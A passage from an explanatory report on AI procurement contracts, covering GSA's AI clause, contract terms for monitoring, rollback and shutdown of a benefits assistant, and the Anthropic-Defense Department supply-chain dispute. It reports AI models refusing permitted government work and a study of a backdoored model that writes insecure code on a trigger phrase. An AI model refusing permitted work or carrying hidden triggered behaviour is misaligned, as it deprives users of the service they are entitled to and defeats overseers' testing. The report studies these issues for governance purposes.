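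If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, meaning the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service, is capped at 25% of the order's value. If removing the system cost $400,000 on a $1 million order, the contractor would pay $250,000 and the agency would pay the other $150,000. In both drafts, this liability arose only when the contractor had broken the "unbiased AI principles", which concerned truthfulness and political neutrality. An assistant that disclosed accurate information to someone not authorized to see it would not have triggered this liability, although other remedies for breach might have applied.

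### What suppliers objected to and what GSA changed

Suppliers objected most strongly that they can't answer for a model they don't control. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's probabilistic system behaves, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software trade body BSA wanted the clause to apply mainly to companies that develop language models, because it thought most service providers couldn't comply. Nvidia raised the reverse concern, that a company that publishes a free model would take on duties to a government it has never dealt with.

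GSA accepted part of this. Its requirements now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but only has to make best efforts to vet those subcontractors. In the separate rule for models that a third party retires, GSA also recognises that a reseller cannot keep a discontinued model available.

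Palantir's argument is sound about blame but weaker about responsibility. The platform provider did not train the model, but it chose the model, configured it and can often replace it. The claimant who loses an appeal can do none of these things. A contract can exempt the provider from liability for the developer's hidden faults and still require the provider to test for them, report them and offer a substitute.

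The coalition also wrote that the big model developers sell on standard terms that a single contractor can't change, and suggested that GSA negotiate with them directly and publish a list of accepted companies. Smaller suppliers would then not have to demand terms they can't get, and the government would use its bargaining power with the companies that start most changes to models. But the list could become a one-time approval unless the agreements behind it also covered later versions.

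The June draft required that a model "must be truthful". The coalition objected that no current model can always be truthful, so every contractor would have been in breach. GSA changed the requirement to reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The coalition also complained that the draft left the liability cap blank and gave contractors no fixed time to correct a fault, and it suggested 30 or 60 days. The final text includes the 25% cap. It makes sense to give a contractor a fixed period to correct a fault before it has to pay, but the office shouldn't have to keep a dangerous assistant running during that period, so the right to suspend needs to be separate from the remedy.

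Some critics worried more about the government than about suppliers. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. The government may also test for any other factor it chooses, so a supplier can't know at signing every requirement its model will have to meet. An advantage of the one-time view is that both sides can read the whole standard before they agree to it. A buyer can keep most of that advantage by fixing the standard in the contract and continuing only the tests after purchase.

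GSA said a highly collaborative process had reduced duplicate burdens in the final text and made the clause more commercially workable. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked for a phased timetable, but the clause took effect three weeks after its release. Officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, welcomed many improvements but said several areas could still keep technology companies out of public contracts. If it is right, continuing terms will leave agencies with fewer suppliers to choose from.

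### Federal policy and the EU's model clauses

M-25-22, the White House memorandum that requires agencies to test AI before award and during use, applies to solicitations issued from October 2025. GSA took the term "American AI Systems" in its March draft from the memorandum. In August 2026 the coalition was still relying on the memorandum, quoting its instruction to communicate "clear and specific requirements" to argue against GSA's wording. The memorandum binds agencies, so a supplier owes nothing under it until an agency puts the terms in a contract.

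The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Nobody can yet say from experience whether seven days is a good notice period or how often a contractor's reasonable efforts produce early access to a model, and records of those lessons would help answer both questions.

The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI put more of the continuing work on the supplier. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to set up a risk management process before delivery and keep it running for the whole agreement. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. If a buyer attached them to an ordinary purchase agreement, the clauses could require the supplier to manage risk for three years while the acceptance term treated its obligations as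 met on the first day, so the buyer would need to specify which term prevails.

### Terms for the benefits office

The office's contract needs a central promise for the terms below to enforce, such as a promise that no more than 1% of the assistant's answers will break the office's listed limits at any time before September 2029.

| Term | What the contract requires | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
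| Baseline | At acceptance, both sides sign a record of the model version, instructions, tools and rulebook, with 20 saved answers to each of 100 questions | In month 14, nobody can show whether a wrong deadline is new |
| Test rights | The office may put its own questions through the live chat window at any time, without warning | The supplier's certificate covers the model but not the assistant |
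| Notice | 30 days before any planned change to the model, instructions, tools or filters; 24 hours after the supplier has reason to suspect a breach of the limits | An update makes the assistant flatter claimants, and nobody announces it |
| Trial period | Old and new versions run together for 30 days, and the new one gets 1% of queries | A new version explains the rules well but misses claimants with no money for food |
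| Rollback | The supplier keeps the last approved version ready for 90 days and restores it within 24 hours of a request | The office discovers a slow decline after the old version has gone |
| Suspension | The office may switch off the assistant, or any one feature, without proving a breach | The assistant shows one claimant another's medical details |
| Exit | The supplier continues the service for up to six months, hands over records in a standard format, then deletes claimants' data and everything made from it | The office stays with a bad assistant because it can't replace it in time |
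| Renewal | The contract never renews automatically; in month 30 the current version takes the full acceptance test | Ten small updates have together raised violations from 1% to 2.6% |

The 1% promise is useful only if both sides can tell when the supplier has broken it. Reviewers who read 400 answers a week will read 5,200 in a 13-week quarter. If the true violation rate is 1%, they would expect to find 52 violations. The contract could treat 70 or more as evidence of a breach. The count would reach 70 by chance in about 1% of quarters if the true rate were exactly 1%, and in about 83% of quarters if the rate had risen to 1.5%.

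Over 12 quarters, an assistant that stays exactly at the limit has about an 11% chance of one false finding. A first count of 70 should trigger a second sample of 5,200 answers, which takes about 87 hours to mark, and the fee should fall only if that sample also reaches 70. An assistant at the limit has about a one in 10,000 chance of reaching 70 twice in a row. The office can still act on safety by suspending a feature before the second result is in.

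An average can hide the worst failures, so the contract should set separate limits for privacy breaches and missed emergencies, and treat any confirmed privacy breach as grounds for immediate correction. During the trial period, a version that receives 1% of traffic would get only about 20 of the 2,000 monthly queries from people with no money for food, so the office should also test it on 300 invented emergencies.

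The contract needs a separate term for changes in the law. The office might promise to send each new rule to the supplier ten working days before the rule takes effect, and the supplier might promise to add it to the assistant's rulebook by the day it takes effect. The office would then be responsible for a wrong deadline if it forgot to send the rule, and the supplier would be in breach if it received the rule and did nothing.

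A 30-day rollback period would often be too short, because the supplier could delete the better version before the reviewers noticed a slow decline. Ninety days gives the office a reasonable chance to react. The supplier should restore the earlier model but keep the current rulebook, because the earlier rulebook contains last year's deadlines.

A supplier that rents its model from a developer can't promise to keep a version that the developer retires. The office can ask for a copy of the developer's retirement notice, as Zava recommends, and require the supplier to name a substitute that has already passed the office's tests. It should also check the retirement date before signing, because a model with four months left won't last through a three-year contract.

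If the office suspended the whole assistant, it would need more than 700 people to answer the about 66,000 queries the assistant handles each day, assuming each query took a caseworker five minutes. The contract therefore allows the office to switch off a single feature, such as access to case records, while the assistant goes on explaining opening hours. For a complete shutdown, the office needs a simple fallback, perhaps a searchable page of benefit rules and a telephone line reserved for emergencies. The contract should also settle who pays, and one fair arrangement is that fees stop if tests confirm a breach and continue if they don't.

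When the contract ends, the supplier should have to delete more than the files that claimants uploaded. GSA's final clause covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies, backups and derivatives, and requires the supplier to document the deletion in writing. If the assistant has memory, the office should add the notes and summaries the assistant has made about claimants. The coalition objected to an earlier version of this term because automatic backups run on fixed cycles and courts sometimes order companies to preserve data. The office could accept a short delay in deleting backups if the supplier agrees not to open them.

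These terms cost money, because the supplier has to keep an old model ready and run two versions at once, and will charge for it. The office can ask bidders to price each term separately to see, for instance, whether 90 days of rollback costs 2% or 20% of the contract price. A small town on a standard subscription may not get any of these terms, even if it asks. It can still record its own baseline, enter a few dozen questions in the chat window every month if the subscription allows it, keep its own copy of important records, and refuse automatic renewal.

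An office that buys a frozen transcription tool for old paper files could reasonably sign a much shorter contract. If the tool runs on the office's own machines and nobody can change it remotely, the office has almost no need for terms on notice, trial periods or rollback. A representation about the tool's test results, an acceptance test and a remedy for hidden defects would cover most of the risk. The office would still want to keep the baseline in case it later installs an update.

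## Who may observe, change and stop the system

The benefits office's contract may let it inspect records, demand an earlier version and order a shutdown, but these rights are useless unless someone has the practical power to carry them out. A continuing requirement needs people who can observe, change and stop the system. Who can do these things depends largely on where the model runs.

### Four places to run the assistant

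So far the assistant has been a **supplier-hosted service**, which sends claimants' questions to the supplier's computers. In a **government cloud**, a cloud company runs the model in an area reserved for public bodies, and the developer may have no access to it there. On an **isolated network**, the office runs the model on its own machines with no outside connection. With **downloaded open weights**, the office uses a model that the developer has published for anyone, and may have no contract with the developer.

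The table gives the usual position, though a contract can alter it.

| Arrangement | Who can observe | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | A duty that would be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-hosted service | Supplier; the office sees its own conversations | Supplier, at any time | Either | The office must keep the accepted version running |
| Government cloud | Office, and the cloud company if the office allows it | Developer builds new versions; the office decides when to install them | Office or cloud company | The developer must report bad answers |
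| Isolated network | Office | Office, using versions the supplier delivers | Office | The supplier must restore an old version within 24 hours |
| Open weights | Office | Office, or anyone it hires | Office, for its own copy | The developer must give the office notice of faults |

A duty is useless if the party that owes it can't perform it. For example, a developer that never sees the assistant's answers may never identify a harmful change, so it could comply with GSA's seven-day notice term for three years without sending a notice.

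Moving the model onto the office's own machines protects the office from hidden updates, but it also gives the office work that the supplier used to do. Suppose researchers discover that a published model reveals personal data in long conversations. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't install it for the office, and it may not know that the office uses the model. The office could hire a contractor to follow such warnings and test the assistant every month, but it would have to give the contractor access to the system.

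### Monitoring and confidentiality

The supplier is probably best at working out why an assistant fails, and the best evidence is what claimants wrote. But claimants may have written about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, so the office has good reason not to let the supplier's staff read it.

GSA's March draft limited human review of government data. Such limits protect the people in the records, but they also keep out reviewers who could explain a fault. GSA has since rewritten the clause twice, so an agency should check the data-handling terms in its own order rather than assume the March limits apply.

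Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies, includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic therefore has no direct view of how these agencies use the model and no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which limits them only by contract.

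The benefits office could run an automated monitor on its own machines and send the supplier only the weekly number of alarms. The monitor described earlier would raise about 4,640 alarms a week, nearly all of them false. If violations became ten times as common, it would raise about 4,950. Chance usually moves the count by about 70, so the supplier could tell that something had changed, but not whether the assistant had become worse at protecting privacy or claimants had started asking different questions.

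To explain the fault, the office could replace the claimant's details in a failed conversation with invented ones, check that the assistant still fails, and send the supplier the invented version. This takes staff time and won't work for every fault, since the failure may depend on a detail the office had to remove. For those cases, the contract could let a few named supplier employees read the original on the office's premises.

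### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, because of a disagreement about limits on use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (now called the Department of War by the government) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department allowed some things that Anthropic's commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

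That autumn, while the two sides discussed a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

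On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

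The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. A buyer can therefore have the legal power to stop a system while still depending on it. That dependence can also make it hard for a supplier to withdraw. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

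### Could Anthropic alter or disable the model?

The case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data. He repeated the first warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions.

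Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The deployed model did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the cloud companies and the department then tested before approving it. The government did not rebut this. It argued that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version.

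This narrower fear has some basis. Betley and colleagues trained a model that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared, which shows that a trained model can pass ordinary tests with a hidden fault. But any developer could build such a model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only difference it identified was its own distrust of Anthropic.

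The department had some reasons for concern. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company for permission when it needed an exception to a prohibition. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that the district court had given too little weight to such uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

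Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

OpenAI's agreement, announced hours after Hegseth's order, suggests that the supplier's technical power was not the main issue. According to Tillipman, OpenAI said that the department would use its models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI would keep control of access, monitoring and enforcement through what it calls a safety stack. If so, OpenAI kept more power over its system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But OpenAI based its limits on existing laws and policies, which the department interprets, while Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

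### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The district court in California ruled for the company on most claims on 27 August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

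| Question | District court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What is the risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
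| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | It stands |

The district court reasoned that a future model creates no emergency, because the department tests each version and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit's majority instead emphasised that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A buyer can keep using an old model, but not indefinitely if its opponents are using newer ones.

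The majority's argument is hard to confine to Anthropic, since every developer shapes its models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case in May. That description also fits Claude's competitors. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deception and subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

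On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Whatever happens, the department does not have to buy Claude, since even the district court left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

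### Whose standard does the monitor apply?

Suppose an analyst asks a model to build profiles of a million US residents from data the government has bought, and that doing so is lawful. If the model refuses, the department's monitor would record a failure and Anthropic's would record a success. More monitoring would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree about what the model did.

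Alignment, as defined at the start, depends on who is entitled to set the intentions and limits. The department has a strong claim because it answers to elected leaders, and Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier is also entitled to decide what it will sell, and the department had accepted the two prohibitions for about two years before it demanded their removal.

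Anthropic's two objections also need different answers. Whether Claude can reliably choose targets is a factual question, so tests could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic knows more about the model's failures and the department knows more about combat, so neither should grade those tests alone. Testing the model can't settle whether the government should conduct mass surveillance that current law allows, because that is a political question.

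Some apparent conflicts over standards result only from how the system was set up. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Refusals that suit the general public may be wrong for people who study dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

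A civilian office could face the same conflict. The benefits office's supplier might prohibit using the assistant to look for signs of fraud in claimants' messages, while the office considers this lawful and useful. GSA's March draft would have favoured the office because, as Tillipman explains, it barred AI systems from refusing work on the basis of a contractor's discretionary policies. The parties should agree on whether such uses are allowed before they sign. Their monitor should count refusals of permitted requests separately from answers to prohibited ones, because a single violation rate would hide the disagreement.

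### Why no contract covers every case

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) why such disagreements will keep arising. They compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that specifies which outcomes an AI system should pursue. Both are meant to make one party act as another wants, and both leave things out. Nobody can foresee every situation, describing even the foreseeable ones takes a lot of work, and some outcomes are too hard to measure for anyone to enforce a term about them.

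Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases would still walk around it, because law, custom and the employer's likely reaction fill gaps in the contract. The authors conclude that AI systems will also need help from outside their written instructions. Today's language models have learned many customs from human text and might well avoid the vase, but their training affects which customs they follow.

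When a contract doesn't specify what a system should do in a particular case, whoever controls the system decides. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this power residual control and linked it to ownership. Suppose a contract requires a benefits assistant to refer anyone who reports having no money, but doesn't say whether this covers reports about someone else. A man then tells the assistant that his neighbour has no money for food. If the supplier hosts the assistant, the supplier might settle the question in its next update without noticing, whereas the benefits office would settle it if the assistant ran on an isolated network.

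The office could instead have staff from both sides meet every month to decide cases the contract does not cover. An agreed expert would settle disagreements within ten days, with the courts as a last resort. Supporters of treating alignment as a one-time requirement could rightly object that this lets the office demand extra work after the supplier has fixed its price. The contract should therefore let the expert interpret its existing limits but not add new ones unless the supplier is paid.

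### The limits of governing by contract

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks the US government is using contracts in place of legislation, which she calls "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which follows public debate and binds everyone, a contract binds only those who sign it. Americans whose data a military AI system analyses take no part in negotiating the contract and may never see its terms.

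The terms can also change quickly. OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on social media a new term under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". Tillipman points out that "intentionally" may still allow the system to gather information about Americans as a by-product of another task.

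Her other main objection concerns remedies. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a contractor that thinks the government has broken a term usually has to keep working and claim money later. If the agreements are "other transactions", a more flexible kind that the Pentagon reportedly used for these deals, even that procedure applies only if the parties include it. Ending the contract does not undo a use that has already happened. Tillipman accepts that technical controls might prevent a prohibited use, but asks which provision would take precedence if OpenAI's safety stack blocked something lawful.

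The best reply is that laws need contracts too. A statute could prohibit mass surveillance with AI, but a contract can assign the jobs of keeping the logs, testing the model and switching it off, which somebody would still have to do. Contracts can also change faster than statutes when the technology changes. They can be drafted openly, as GSA showed when it published its clause in draft and revised it after comments. For the benefits office, privacy and benefits law already set most of the important limits, and the contract mainly has to make the assistant follow them.

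This reply works well for benefits advice but not for surveillance or lethal force, where the government buys the system, interprets the law and is the party whose conduct needs limiting. Limits that protect people outside the contract belong in public law, enforced by someone other than the buyer. But Congress may take years to act, and until it does, a flawed contractual limit is probably better than none.

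### Choosing the monitor

Four kinds of organisation could monitor the benefits assistant, but none combines good access, the right skills and a clear incentive to report bad news.

| Monitor | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Nearly complete if it hosts the system; perhaps none otherwise | Knows the model, but not the local rules | Bad results may cost it fees, though a scandal would cost more |
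| Office | Its own conversations and complaints | Knows the rules; may have no AI specialists | Wants good service, but may not want to admit a bad purchase |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the contract grants | Can specialise in testing | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss it |
| Regulator | Can have legal power to demand records from many buyers | Varies with its budget | Answers to the public, but may be reluctant to embarrass another part of government |

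The Anthropic dispute illustrates an incentive problem on the buyer's side. The Defense Department's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The district court for the Northern District of California held that this broke the rules. Michael may have believed what he wrote, but a negotiator who has just failed to get a concession is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous. The benefits office should likewise not let the staff who chose the assistant decide whether it has failed.

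Where the model runs may restrict who can monitor it. On an isolated network, the supplier can't monitor it, and an outside evaluator would need permission to enter the building. In a hosted service, the office can read the model's answers but not its internal activity. For high-risk systems, EU law gives monitoring duties to both the provider and the deployer, though neither is independent of the purchase.

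The benefits office could sensibly begin with reviews by its own staff, who know the rules and can read real conversations. The supplier can investigate the faults they find. An outside evaluator could check the reviewers by re-marking 50 of the 400 answers they mark each week, which takes less than an hour. If 1% of answers contain a violation, the evaluator's sample would include about 26 violations a year, and reviewers who missed a quarter of all violations would have missed six or seven of these. The evaluator needs a fixed term so that neither the office nor the supplier can dismiss it for an unwelcome report. A small town could share an evaluator with others that use the same product.

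### Whether the buyer is ready

An office may have every power in its contract and still lack the people and money to use them. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes a framework, institutional alignment readiness, for checking whether an institution is ready for a particular AI system. The framework has five dimensions, applied here to the benefits office.

| Dimension | Question for the benefits office |
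|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can order a shutdown at nine on a Saturday evening? |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Do the test questions represent claimants who write in other languages? |
| Human oversight capacity | Are there enough caseworkers to take the emergencies the assistant passes on? |
| Fiscal sustainability | Is there money for reviewers in the third year? |
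| Regulatory alignment readiness | May reviewers legally read claimants' conversations? |

The framework comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need help. Developers had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took more than six additional months because they had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, the school system's internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to refer children for help, and a plan for continuing the work when leaders changed.

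Legara and colleagues say both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. Two cases can't show how common this is, and the researchers don't claim that their framework predicts success. The framework also has no passing score. A missing legal basis for sharing data might stop a project, while a shortage of trained staff might only limit it to a pilot.

The researchers intend the framework for decisions before wider deployment, and they recommend assessing some dimensions, such as data, repeatedly during development. An office can also become less ready after deployment, just as a model can become less aligned. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, describes how this could happen on a larger scale. The strategy treats testing and contracting procedures as obstacles that a new board can waive, and the "any lawful use" term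 leaves the government with more of the risk to manage. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the staff who would manage it.

The benefits office should therefore ask the five questions again at each renewal and after any large cut in staff. Suppose it loses half its evening caseworkers in month 20. The assistant may still identify every claimant with no money for food, but nobody would be there to take the call. The office could hire replacements, direct those claimants to an emergency telephone line, or switch the assistant off in the evenings until it has enough staff.
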